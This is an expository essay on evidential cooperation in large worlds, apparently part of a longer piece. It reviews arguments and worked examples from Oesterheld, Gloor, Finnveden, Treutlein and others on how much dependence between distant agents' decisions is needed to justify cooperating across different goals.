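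Anyone who thinks Alice's choice bears on Bob's has to explain which of his options corresponds to which of hers. The usual proposal is to compare more abstract choices, such as whether to adopt a rule of helping other reasoners achieve their goals.

### Matching reasons instead of acts

People routinely treat different acts as corresponding. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017), which set out ECL under its earlier name, describes a woman who hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. A few days later, a man hurts his left arm. We expect him to bandage it with his right hand, rather than copy her by bandaging his uninjured right arm, because like her, he wants to stop the bleeding.

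Oesterheld generalises from this that if someone does something only for a certain reason, her act is no evidence about what people who don't care about that reason will do. Someone who cooperates because of the superrational argument therefore learns nothing from her choice about what people who dismiss the argument will do.

Considering the reasons behind choices also rules out an obvious way to cheat. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player called Dennis wants everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to make an exception for him. Dennis makes one because he wants to defect while everyone else cooperates, and a player called Dana who reasons the same way will make an exception for Dana. So if Dennis's choice is evidence of anything, it is evidence that the others will defect too.

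Two people can act for the same reason without knowing how much that reason requires of each of them. Oesterheld shows this with three players who reason alike and can send each other cake but can't communicate. The values in each row are on that player's own scale.

| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
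| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

All three players would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes (a utility of 5 instead of 3), player 2 with one strawberry cake (4 instead of 3) and player 3 with two vanilla cakes (2 instead of 1). But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit all three, and none of them is clearly the one that "cooperate" refers to. If player 1 sends strawberry cake to player 2, she can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return, even if she knows that they follow the same algorithm.

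Oesterheld suspects that no simple principle determines how decisions in different situations correlate. He compares the problem to one in Kant's ethics, where we have to identify the maxim behind an act before we can ask whether everyone could follow it, and nobody has a precise method for identifying the maxim. He thinks the question about correlations, unlike the one about maxims, probably has a correct answer, which would follow from a full theory of how agents should make decisions and form beliefs. That is less reassuring if reasoners can disagree about c without either being wrong, as with programs that read each other's code.

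### Rules and heuristics

Oesterheld's way around the problem is for all the players to adopt the same standard for judging outcomes and let their acts follow from it. The standard is a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where λ₁ is the weight on the first player's goals, and so on. Each player works out which combination of acts would make u* highest and does their part. One player may send cake and another only receive it, but both have made the same choice, which is to adopt u*.

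The weights on each player's goals are hard to choose. A player who gives her own goals extra weight has evidence that the others favour theirs, and they all miss some of the gains from trade. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the utility functions have no common unit. Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 could require a millionaire to spend half her fortune on a beggar's goals and get little back. She would have no reason to accept, so the beggar's acceptance would be poor evidence that she accepts too.

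Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give every player the same expected gain. He admits that this is underspecified, since one can measure a player's gain against a world in which nobody compromises or against one in which only that player refuses. He also points out that in the cake example, once the players know who owns what, no set of weights reliably benefits all three. Unless there is a tie, u* favours giving all the strawberry cake to one player and all the vanilla to one player, so at least one player gets no cake. In a tie, u* doesn't determine who should get the cake.

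In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, the original name for ECL), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor (2018) recommends simple rules that approximate a detailed compromise function. He calls these rules cooperation heuristics, and thinks that consulting the function itself for every decision would take too much effort and be too unreliable. One example is to benefit other cooperators' goals considerably when this takes little sacrifice, and not to harm them for a small gain.

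Gloor lists many ways distant cooperators might differ. Some goals are more common, better known or easier to promote than others, and some civilisations are more advanced. He argues that whether such differences make two decisions too dissimilar to correspond depends on how abstractly the agents think about the decision. For example, two agents could be following the same heuristic even if one works on a project that many others favour and the other works on a rare goal that she is unusually well placed to promote.

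He also describes a failure he calls "superrationalizing", in which the heuristic someone thinks she is following isn't the one that guides her. Suppose Alice's goals are popular. She decides that rough thinking about other people's goals is good enough and that everyone should just support widely favoured projects. She expects others to be equally casual, which would suit her. But she is content to be casual only because her goals are popular, and people with rare goals don't share that reason. Like Dennis, she has made an exception for herself, but hers is harder to notice because it lies in her motive rather than in the wording of the rule.

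Gloor proposes finding out what would most benefit each goal that people on Earth hold, then doing whatever one is best placed to do compared with other participants. For unfamiliar goals, he suggests choosing which to study by lottery. The lottery works only if people follow through on an unwelcome result, since someone who would ignore it can't expect her counterparts to follow through either. He ends the post unconvinced that ECL has strong implications for what people should do.

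### A joint policy that everyone expects to gain from

A heuristic such as "help when it requires little sacrifice" doesn't specify how much Bob should do for Alice. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* proposes a procedure that would. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, so two agents in very different situations can take the same action by following the procedure. Alice would follow or approximate it in these steps.

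1. She considers everyone else who is deciding what to do, and looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to each of them and to her.
2. She estimates how much more likely the others are to follow a similar procedure if she follows it than if she simply pursues her own goals. She keeps a policy only if, on that estimate, she expects it to serve her goals better than simply pursuing them would.
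3. She repeats the test from every other agent's standpoint, using the dependence that *that agent* believes it has. Bob's estimate may differ from hers because he has different information. The policy has to pass for everyone.
4. From the policies that remain, she picks one that is easy to agree on. It should share the gains fairly and leave no way to make one agent better off, by its own beliefs, without making another worse off. It should also be an obvious choice, or else still work if the others arrive at a slightly different policy.
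5. She does her part.

If every estimate in the second and third steps is 0, the only policy left is for everyone to pursue their own goals. Finnveden expects the estimates to be higher. The procedure requires an agent to depart from its own goals only when it expects to gain by doing so, and this reason for following the procedure doesn't depend on paperclips, staples or factories. So Alice's decision to follow it plausibly corresponds to Bob's.

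He illustrates the procedure with money. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. They choose without seeing what the other does. Each thinks that the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if they follow it themselves, so c is 0.5 both ways. If the policy has Bob transfer t dollars, their expected gains are

Alice: 0.5t − 1

Bob: 0.5 × 5 − t = 2.5 − t

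Alice gains if the transfer t is more than $2, and Bob gains if it is less than $2.50. A transfer of $2.33 leaves each of them about $0.17 ahead, and Finnveden suggests that equal gains would be the most natural choice.

A suitable transfer t has to be more than 1/c for Alice and less than 5c for Bob, so one exists only if 5c² is greater than 1, which means c has to be above about 0.45. For any two people, at least one of whom can scale their help up or down, Finnveden's condition is that the product of both values of c and both leverages is greater than 1. In this example the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

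An equal gain isn't the only natural choice, though. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains, and Treutlein thinks distant agents could find it an obvious point to settle on. If we apply it to the expected gains above, Bob transfers $2.25. If we apply it to what the two would gain if both were sure to do their part, he transfers $3. The $3 transfer gives each of them $2 in practice, but Bob, who puts c at 0.5, expects to lose $0.50 and so won't agree.

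The difference between $2.25 and $2.33 hardly matters to Alice, but rival rules also affect the 0.5, which matters more. If some reasoners like Bob equalise gains, some use one version of the Nash solution and others use rules that Alice hasn't thought of, her choice of one rule is weaker evidence of a transfer above $2 than the general argument for cooperation suggests. On Earth, conventions often settle such questions, as with which side of the road to drive on, but Oesterheld notes that agents in different parts of the universe share no conventions.

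The agents may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing. Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes another agent with three options. It can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or give us nothing. We can transfer any sum to it. We might assume that it would give us the free dollar by default, while it might assume that its default is to give us nothing. Its cooperation is then worth $9 to us by our reckoning and $10 by its reckoning. Even if our choices were certain to match, equal gains would require us to transfer $5 on our assumption and $5.50 on its assumption.

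### A bargain that leaves someone out

Finnveden points out a more serious flaw. His procedure compares following it with pursuing one's own goals, but agents can also look for another way to cooperate that benefits them more. He gives a game with three players, whom we can call Ida, Jon and Kay. Each has a button.

- Ida's button takes $1 from her and $1 from Kay, and gives Jon $3.
- Jon's button takes $1 from him and $1 from Kay, and gives Ida $3.
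- Kay's button takes $1 from her and gives Ida and Jon $1 each.

They can also transfer money to one another.

| | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ida and Jon press | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All three press | $3 | $3 | −$3 |
| All three press and share the money equally | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The last row passes Finnveden's tests, since all three do better than if nobody cooperated. But Ida and Jon can get $2 each without Kay. A deal that gave them at least that much without Kay losing money would need $4, and the three can produce only $3. So any three-way deal leaves Ida or Jon worse off than a deal between the two of them, or leaves Kay worse off than if nobody cooperated. Finnveden expects Ida and Jon to leave Kay out. Ida can reason that if she follows a rule of cooperating with Jon and ignoring Kay, Jon will probably do the same, and Jon's cooperation is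 all she wants. This inference is no weaker than the one Finnveden's procedure relies on.

Kay's position shows what is wrong with the comparison. If she thought her refusal made it likely that nobody would cooperate, she would have a good reason to refuse, since she does better if nobody cooperates than if only Ida and Jon do. To take part, she has to believe something else, perhaps that the other two will press their buttons whatever she does but will probably compensate her if she helps. If she presses and they pay her $0.75 each, she loses $1.50 instead of $2, and they gain $2.25 each instead of $2. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this belief into a general procedure, or whether it would be reasonable for Kay to hold it.

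Treutlein finds the same problem in his formal model. In one example, two players each have a private goal and share a common goal. A third player benefits when they pursue the private goals. If everyone does so, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. If the first two pursue their common goal instead, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. Another option would give 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than 5, 5 and 15, but the first two prefer 8. So no deal is stable if the third player insists on at least 15. Treutlein also proves that a stable deal always exists if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions and anyone left out must take into account the bargains the rest might make among themselves. In the button game, this means measuring Kay's gain from −$2 rather than $0.

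Ida may still have a reason to include Kay. Oesterheld argues that excluding others from a compromise because we can do better without them gives us evidence that others exclude us. Finnveden allows that the result might change in a wider setting where it matters to treat people fairly. If Ida had an equal chance of being in any of the three positions, and everyone chose alike, she would expect $1 from the equal split but only about $0.67 if the two stronger players excluded the third. So she should include Kay if she is choosing how to treat weaker parties in general, but not if she is choosing only how to treat Kay. Both descriptions are true of what she does, and the argument for cooperating doesn't determine which one other people's choices correspond to.

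### Committing to help

Nguyen and Aldred concede that uncertainty about which acts count as cooperation is "a real challenge" to ECL, and they mention an unpublished argument that differences in options make ECL irrelevant. They think these problems reduce the value of ECL but don't defeat it, mainly because they are optimistic about three claims.

- Many different agents will think of the same option, which is to commit from now on to do one's best for the combined goals of one's partners in ECL.
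- Agents can make such a commitment.
- All of them are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

If these claims are true, Alice's commitment is evidence of Bob's, even though she has a factory and he has wire. Each then does whatever the commitment requires.

A reader's reply to Nguyen and Aldred calls this "a huge crux" for how common ECL is and how relevant it is to us. The reader finds the claim plausible enough to count somewhat in ECL's favour, but isn't convinced that a person who intends to help can make her future self do it. Suppose Alice resolves on Monday to help distant reasoners, and on Friday has to choose between making 2 paperclips and 6 staples. Her choice on Friday is a new decision, and if it corresponds to anyone's, it corresponds to those of people in situations like hers on Friday. She knows by then that she isn't just following a rule of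 maximising combined goals, so making staples wouldn't show that her Monday resolution had bound her, or that anyone else's had bound them.

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will make the same resolution with probability 0.8 if she makes it and 0.1 if she doesn't. If their resolutions settle what they later do, c is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and she has a strong reason to make hers. If they don't, and she has made hers, then on Friday the probability that Bob made his is 0.8 whatever she does. Her act could only be evidence about whether he carries out his resolution, and the differences between their situations matter again for that question.

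The reply also considers weaker methods, such as spending time among people with other values to become more inclined to help them. Its writer would be wary of changing their values irreversibly because of such a difficult argument. An ideal agent could make a commitment that lapsed if the argument turned out to be confused, but people can't do that reliably. The more precisely someone specifies the methods to use, the more unusual her decision becomes, so fewer distant agents face a similar one.

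One answer is that a rational agent doesn't need to bind herself in advance, because she will later do what she would have committed to. In Oesterheld's cake machine example, two agents know that tomorrow they will share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Suppose the flavours are equally likely. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. Each can press a button to get 1 cake or a button to send the other agent 1.2 cakes. A cake of the less preferred flavour has utility 1, so each agent expects 1.5 if both always keep their cake, 1.8 if both always send it, and 2.2 if all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. So today they should both choose the last rule. If the machine then makes vanilla, on this view the strawberry lover has to send cake to the other agent and gets nothing, though she could have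 kept a cake.

An agent who sticks to the rule has made an abstract choice that controls what she does later. Gloor doubts that people can reason this way once the time for a commitment has passed. He adds that most people have a rough idea of whether such a rule would favour their goals. Someone who adopts it because she senses that it will favour hers can't treat her choice as evidence that people who expect to lose will adopt it too.

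### Whether abstraction finds a dependence or assumes one

Any two acts share some description, so an abstract description that fits both agents is no evidence that their choices depend on each other. Finnveden's procedure turns a given amount of dependence into terms that both agents can accept, but it doesn't provide evidence of that dependence either. The amount is an estimate used in the second and third steps, and in the dollar example he stipulates that c is 0.5.

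He expects c to be high because of a separate argument, that the case for following the procedure is the same for everyone. That argument can establish a dependence if each agent considers this general case, decides on the basis of it, and acts accordingly. Describing the choices abstractly then reveals something the agents have in common that their acts don't show. We can test this for Alice by asking whether she would have adopted the rule in Bob's position, or in Kay's. If she wouldn't, she adopted it partly because it suited her, and her adopting it is weaker evidence about Bob and Kay.

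On the strict view, which makes goals part of the decision function, describing a choice more abstractly doesn't link agents with different goals. "Adopt the rule" is one more output of Alice's function, and Bob's function is as separate from hers as it was when the options were paperclips and staples. Anyone who claims that abstract choices link these agents must first reject the strict view on other grounds.

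On the evidential view, making a rule more abstract can either raise or lower c. More agents can adopt a general rule for the same reasons, but it settles less of what they will do. In the original two-factory case, suppose Alice's decision to adopt a rule of helping makes Bob 64 percentage points more likely to adopt it, as in the example of the similar teachers. If Bob always interprets the rule as she hopes, c is 0.64. If he does so only 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing for her, c is about 0.38, which is still above the threshold of 1/3. If he does so half the time, c is 0.32, and she should make paperclips.

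## How much dependence evidential cooperation in large worlds needs

The threshold of 1/3 applies to a world with one Alice and one Bob. ECL is about a world with a great many agents like each of them, where Alice's choice is also evidence about what distant agents who want paperclips do. If she gives up paperclips to make staples, they probably do too, and she cares about the paperclips they give up. Whether she should help therefore depends on how strongly her choice is linked to the choices of agents with Bob's goal, compared with those of agents who share hers.

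### The argument and its premises

Oesterheld introduces ECL with a variant of Hofstadter's game in which twenty people who reason alike each choose between adding $5 to their own payoff and adding $2 to everyone else's. He argues from six premises that agents scattered across a very large universe are in much the same position.

1. The universe contains very many agents who think about problems of this kind, most of them far out of one another's reach.
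2. An agent has reason to act on what her choice implies about other agents' choices, even if it has no effect on them.
3. Some of these agents have goals that differ from hers.
4. When agents with other goals decide whether to help, they decide as she does, so that her helping makes theirs more likely.
5. They care about what happens in her part of the universe, and she cares about what happens in theirs.
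6. Agents can sometimes do much more for other goals than it costs their own, and know enough about those goals to do it.

In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents who care about other things. Elsewhere, an agent who values art and interesting events has few ways left to add more of either to her world, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering there. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

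The person who helps you needn't be the person you help. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, describe three agents with very similar decision procedures, each of whom can benefit one of the others but not the one who can benefit her. Each still has a reason to give if all three see the choice as one between giving and keeping, because her giving is then evidence that her benefactor gives.

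Premise 4 is the one in dispute among the four views of Alice and Bob. Oesterheld defends it by pointing out that a decision theory such as EDT is compatible with a very large range of minds and values. This defense leaves open how strong the dependence is.

Oesterheld applies the argument to distant agents because on Earth we usually have better evidence about what people will do than our own choices provide. He imagines a postal worker who predicts players' replies almost perfectly and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her choice then gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so cooperating no longer looks worthwhile. We can't receive such predictions about agents outside the observable universe.

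### Why a large world changes the sum

Dependence on any one distant agent is probably weak, but Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for it. If Alice's cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators, however many others ignore the argument. He adds that the extra cooperation is nearly certain as long as the agents' choices are mostly independent of one another. If the 1% instead stands for a small chance that all billion choices are tied to hers, Alice is betting on an unlikely outcome.

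But a larger world multiplies the losses as well as the gains. Suppose there are a million factory owners like Alice, who want paperclips, and a million like Bob, who want staples. Finnveden calls them clippers and staplers. Suppose also that if Alice helps, each other clipper is 20 percentage points more likely to help, and each stapler is 10 points more likely. Each clipper who helps gives up 2 paperclips, and each stapler who helps makes 6 paperclips. Alice should expect the following changes in the number of paperclips.

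Lost: 2 + 0.2 × 999,999 × 2 ≈ 400,000

Gained: 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 6 = 600,000

So she should help. With only one Bob and the same c of 0.1, she would give up 2 paperclips for an expected 0.6. In the large world, her own 2 paperclips hardly matter, because other clippers give up almost all the paperclips lost.

If both figures were a hundred times smaller, she would lose about 4,000 and gain 6,000, so she should still help. If only the link to staplers were weaker, at 5 points instead of 10, she would lose 400,000 and gain 300,000, so she should make paperclips. ECL is therefore not refuted if our choices are only very weak evidence about what distant agents do, provided there are enough of those agents, but it may be refuted if our choices are much weaker evidence about agents with other goals than about agents who share our goals.

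Nguyen and Aldred reach the same conclusion with a different set-up. You are one of a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can take $1 for their own values or produce $3 and split it equally among all million agents' values. Choosing an option raises the probability that another agent chooses it by 0.002 if they share your values and by 0.001 if they don't. Taking the dollar brings your values about $21, of which $20 comes from agents who share them. Producing the $3 brings about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. If the increase for agents with other values were 0.0002 instead of 0.001, producing the $3 would bring less than $7. The two options are equally good when that increase is about a third of the increase for agents who share your values.

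### The condition for a trade

Finnveden derives a general condition for two groups. Let nA be the number of clippers and nB the number of staplers, and define the other quantities as follows.

- cAB is how much more likely a clipper thinks each stapler is to cooperate if she does, and cAA is the same for each other clipper. cBA and cBB are a stapler's figures for clippers and for other staplers.
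- A clipper who cooperates gives up lA of what clippers want and produces gB of what staplers want.
- A stapler who cooperates gives up lB of what staplers want and produces gA of what clippers want.

A clipper gains from the deal if

cAB × nB × gA > cAA × nA × lA

and a stapler gains if

cBA × nA × gB > cBB × nB × lB.

Suppose staplers can scale their part up or down by a factor k, which multiplies both gA and lB. Clippers then want k to be above a certain minimum, and staplers want it to be below a certain maximum. The minimum is lower than the maximum, so that some k suits both, exactly when

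(cAB × cBA) / (cAA × cBB) × (gA / lB) × (gB / lA) > 1.

The last two terms are the groups' leverages. The first term, a dependence factor, compares the dependence between agents with different goals to the dependence between agents with the same goal. Units don't matter, because each group's gain is divided by a loss in the same units.

In Finnveden's example, Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 for either. She can make 6 staples for each paperclip she gives up, and he can make 1 paperclip for each staple he gives up. If c is 0.1 both ways and they are the only two agents, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far below the 1 needed for a trade. In a large world with c at 0.1 across goals and 0.2 within them, the dependence factor is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a trade is possible. Let k be the number of paperclips each stapler makes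 for every paperclip a clipper gives up. If the groups are the same size, clippers gain when k is above 2 and staplers gain when it is below 3. At 2.5, every clipper gives up a paperclip to make 6 staples, and every stapler gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips.

The same formula covers the case with two agents if cAA includes an agent's influence on herself, which is 1. cAA is then 1 when Alice is the only clipper, and it falls towards 0.2 as the number of other clippers grows. Since cAA can't be more than 1, a larger world can only make the condition easier to meet for a given cAB and cBA.

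Group sizes cancel out because the terms of trade can adjust to them. If there were ten times as many clippers as staplers, k would have to be between 20 and 30, or each clipper could do a tenth as much. But group sizes still affect how much each agent gives up in a deal. In the two-factory case with 100 clippers for each stapler and equal dependence on everyone, a stapler can make at most 6 paperclips, so the clippers won't give up more than 6 between them, or 0.06 each. That is 3% of what each could make, so ECL barely changes what clippers do, even though the deal exists.

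### How far the ratio can fall

In the two-factory case, both leverages are 3, so their product is 9. If the ratio of dependence across goals to dependence within them is the same on both sides, the condition is that 9 times the square of this ratio is greater than 1, so the ratio must be above 1/3.

This changes the verdict in the example of the similar teachers. There, Bob's love of staples made him respond only half as strongly to the argument for helping, so c was 0.32 and Alice kept her factory on paperclips. Another clipper with her training would respond as strongly as she does, which makes cAA 0.64. Alice's ratio is 0.32/0.64 = 0.5, so in a large world she should help. Bob's figure is also 0.32 for clippers but only 0.16 for other staplers, because they respond as weakly as he does. His ratio is 0.32/0.16 = 2, so he should help as well. The dependence factor is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as high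 as it would be if they had the same goal.

Finnveden expects the factor to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, since agents usually have more influence on those who resemble them, but he hasn't worked out which beliefs would guarantee this. One sufficient condition is that both groups are very large and everyone's estimates come from one probability distribution that treats the members of each group alike. The factor is then the square of the correlation between the unknown share of clippers who help and the unknown share of staplers who help. It is 1 in the teachers' example because a single fact, whether the argument convinces people with that training, determines both shares. So Alice can ask how much she would learn about staplers' cooperation from finding out how many clippers cooperate, and doesn't need to ask how much Bob's reasoning resembles hers in general.

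DiGiovanni and Buhler think that agents are linked mainly to those who share their goals, so they would answer "very little". The table gives the leverage a trade needs if they are right about the size of the ratio.

| Dependence across goals divided by dependence within them | Product of leverages must exceed | Leverage each side needs, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 |
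| 1/10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 100 |

At a ratio of 1/10, Alice and Bob would each have to make more than 10 units of the other's good for every unit they give up. Such opportunities may exist, as in Oesterheld's example of the reducer of suffering, but they are rarer than opportunities with a leverage of 3, and Alice and Bob would both need one.

Oesterheld's illustrative calculation corresponds to the top row. He assumes that all the agents' choices match perfectly, whatever their goals, and finds that each agent should help others whenever this produces more total benefit than helping itself. He concludes that "our own preferences have no priority". He defends the simplification by saying that many weak correlations have similar implications to a few strong ones. That is true if correlations are as strong between agents with different goals as between agents who share goals, but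 if they are weaker when goals differ, our own preferences do have priority.

### What the condition assumes

The inequality is simple because Finnveden assumes the agents are very uniform. He is optimistic that cooperation would still be possible with moderate variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find.

- Every clipper is in the same situation as Alice in all the respects that the formula covers, including how much influence she thinks she has, and every stapler is in the same situation as Bob.
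- All of this is common knowledge. Everyone knows the figures, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on, so everyone can do the calculation and expect the others to match it.
- The two groups agree about how many of each there are.
- At least one group can scale its help up or down in proportion to the cost.

The third assumption could easily fail. Finnveden points out that agents may treat their own existence as evidence that their kind is common. Suppose clippers think they outnumber staplers two to one, and staplers think the reverse. Each group then counts its own losses double relative to the other's help, which divides the product by 4. In Finnveden's example, the product falls from 1.5 to 0.375 and the trade no longer works. In the two-factory case, the ratio would have to be above 2/3 instead of 1/3.

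The condition also requires cAB and cBA to be positive. If both were negative, their product would still be positive and the inequality could hold, although each group would lose by helping. Oesterheld thinks negative dependence is implausible, because learning that a random agent cooperates should make us think cooperation is more common. He also shows that the average covariance between the choices of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is practically zero when n is large. But this average covers all pairs, including those within a group. If all clippers always made the same choice and all staplers always made the opposite one, the average for two equally large groups could be exactly at that limit. So the bound doesn't rule out negative dependence between groups with different goals, which leaves only Oesterheld's first argument against it.

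### Bargaining with unknown partners

Real agents wouldn't know which goals exist elsewhere or how common they are. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem that includes this uncertainty. Each of n players lives in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of her values and circumstances. She knows her own type and has beliefs about the others'. An agreement assigns an act to every type. Treutlein assumes that each player's act adds to every other player's utility independently of what the rest do, which excludes goals such as raising the average happiness across all universes.

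When n is large, what a player does for herself in her own universe is negligible, as in Finnveden's derivation. An agreement then benefits a type if

the sum, over all other types, of (probability of that type × gain from its cooperation)

is greater than

probability of her own type × loss from its cooperation.

Alice's probabilities are the shares of other players she believes are staplers and clippers. If she is certain that everyone is a clipper, no trade can benefit her.

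This condition contains no c, because Treutlein treats doubts about similarity as part of the beliefs about types. He divides each type into players who follow an equivalent decision procedure and those who don't, and assumes that the second group's choices are independent of the first group's. Suppose Alice thinks that half of all players are clippers and half are staplers, and that 60% of the clippers but only 20% of the staplers decide as she does. Then 30% of all players are clippers who decide as she does, and 10% are staplers who do. Only the ratio of these shares matters, so she should act as if everyone decided as she does and 75% of them were clippers. She expects to gain 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 paperclips from the staplers' help and lose 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 from the clippers', so she breaks even. The ratio of 10% to 30% is 1/3, as in the two-factory case. Treutlein mentions that a player could,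 like the sceptics, doubt that other types are similar to her without doubting that her own type is.

Agents in ECL don't make offers or sign agreements, so using a bargaining model needs a justification. Treutlein argues that agents have to settle on some compromise, and that one supported by plausible principles is more likely to occur to distant reasoners as well. He therefore favours the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of the agents' gains. It leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement, wastes no possible gains, and doesn't depend on the units in which we measure utility. He also finds it very appealing that if we fix some players' payoffs and let the others renegotiate, they arrive at the same result as before.

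In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's goal gains 1 for each unit spent on it, while Bob's goal has diminishing returns. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives her about 11.3 and him about 3.8.

Maximizing Oesterheld's weighted sum of utilities can leave someone worse off. Treutlein gives an example in which the weights are based on how much each player's utility varies. Compared with no agreement, the resulting outcome lowers one player's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the first player would refuse.

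He also shows that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, meaning that the players could hold beliefs about one another under which everyone does best by carrying it out. This extends Spohn's general result to players who are unsure of one another's types. Neither result shows that the players will hold such beliefs. If their choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are those in which each player pursues only her own goals.

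The model is most informative about the size of the gains. Treutlein considers two types with equal resources and diminishing returns. Gains are largest when each type thinks the other is as common as itself. As each type's belief in the other falls, gains decline roughly with the square of that belief if utility is the square root of resources, a pattern Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". Alice spends less on Bob's goal because she expects less in return, and she also gives less weight to what she receives. With logarithmic utility, where returns diminish faster, the gains are larger and fall more slowly.

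We can see the difference if every agent divides 1,000 units of a resource between the two goals, and spending r units on a goal produces a utility of either √r or log(1 + r).

| Weight on the other type divided by weight on one's own | Share spent on the other goal (square root) | Gain from trade (square root) | Share spent on the other goal (logarithm) | Gain from trade (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
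| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 12% | 33% | 36% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 22% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 5% |

With diminishing returns, trade is still worthwhile at a low ratio, because the first units spent on a neglected goal do a lot of good. Each side gives until its leverage, the benefit to the other goal per unit lost to its own, falls to the inverse of the ratio. At a ratio of 1/10, it stops when one more unit of benefit to the other goal reduces the benefit to its own by a tenth of a unit. How quickly returns diminish determines whether it gives 1% of its resources or 9% before stopping.

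Treutlein did much of this work in 2018 and names several gaps. In his model, the players share a common prior, a single set of initial beliefs that each player updates on learning her type, and he would like to relax this assumption. The model also has only finitely many agents, although ECL is most plausible in an infinite universe.

### What ECL would change in practice

Any estimate of the ratio is guesswork, as the people who have tried to estimate it acknowledge. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively estimates that accepting ECL should make us value helping a random distant civilisation 1.5 to 10 times more. The help he has in mind is trying to make AI whose values differ from its makers' intentions behave better towards such civilisations.

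He starts with f, the average overlap between our values and those of a random civilisation. Without ECL, a benefit to such a civilisation is worth f times as much as the same benefit to our own values. With ECL, our choice to help is also evidence that others help random civilisations, while our choice to benefit ourselves is evidence that others benefit themselves. Let b/a be our average influence on civilisations that don't share our values divided by our average influence on those that do. The weight on a random civilisation's values then rises from f to

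f + (1 − f) × b/a

and dividing this by f gives the factor by which ECL raises it.

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18%. He puts a 1/3 probability on having simple values that a third of evolved civilisations share, and 2/3 on having complex values, in which case he would care about benefits to other civilisations 10% as much as his own. He guesses that b/a is 1/3, though he feels "pretty clueless". With these guesses, the weight rises from 18% to about 45%, a factor of about 2.5.

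| b/a | Weight if f is 18% | Factor | Weight if f is 2% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.6 | 100% | 50 |
| 1/3 | 45% | 2.5 | 35% | 17 |
| 1/10 | 26% | 1.5 | 12% | 5.9 |
| 1/100 | 19% | 1.05 | 3% | 1.5 |

If the ratio is 1/10, Finnveden's factor falls to the bottom of his range, and if it is 1/100, ECL makes almost no difference to someone who cares about other civilisations as much as Finnveden does. The factor can be large for someone who cares about them very little, but then it multiplies a small number. For example, at a ratio of 1/10, a person with an f of 2% ends up giving other civilisations' values 12% of the weight of her own.

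The ratio appears only once in this calculation because Finnveden assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice, with a similar cost and benefit, and would value our help about as much as we would value theirs. He calls this assumption "a bit shaky". He leaves out civilisations controlled by misaligned AIs and thinks including them wouldn't change the result much, because they are probably not much more numerous than evolved civilisations and he sees a weaker case that their choices depend on ours.

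Finnveden's sources for the ratio include a blog post by Treutlein, which offers a wager for acting as if one's choices correlate with those of more agents than one's exact copies. A reader objected that these additional agents could still share one's values, so the wager gives no reason to act differently. The inequality supports this objection, because an argument that raises our estimates of dependence on all agents by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

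Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* considers people who disagree about the long-term future, some of whom want above all to bring about good things and others to prevent suffering. It gives an argument on each side about whether a person's choice is equally good evidence about both groups. The case for ECL is nearly the same whatever one values, which suggests that it is. But we learn how people in general respond to that case mostly by observing other people, so our own choice may add information mainly about those who are especially like us, and shared values may be part of that likeness.

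Overall, he thinks his decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should care at least 10% as much about their values. He recommends that the two groups help each other when the leverage is high, choose work partly by comparative advantage, and avoid gains that do the other group a lot of harm. He also recommends that they put less effort into struggles over whose values prevail. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random alien values more than half the weight of our own, so he expects it to have only a small effect on how much we should worry about human extinction.

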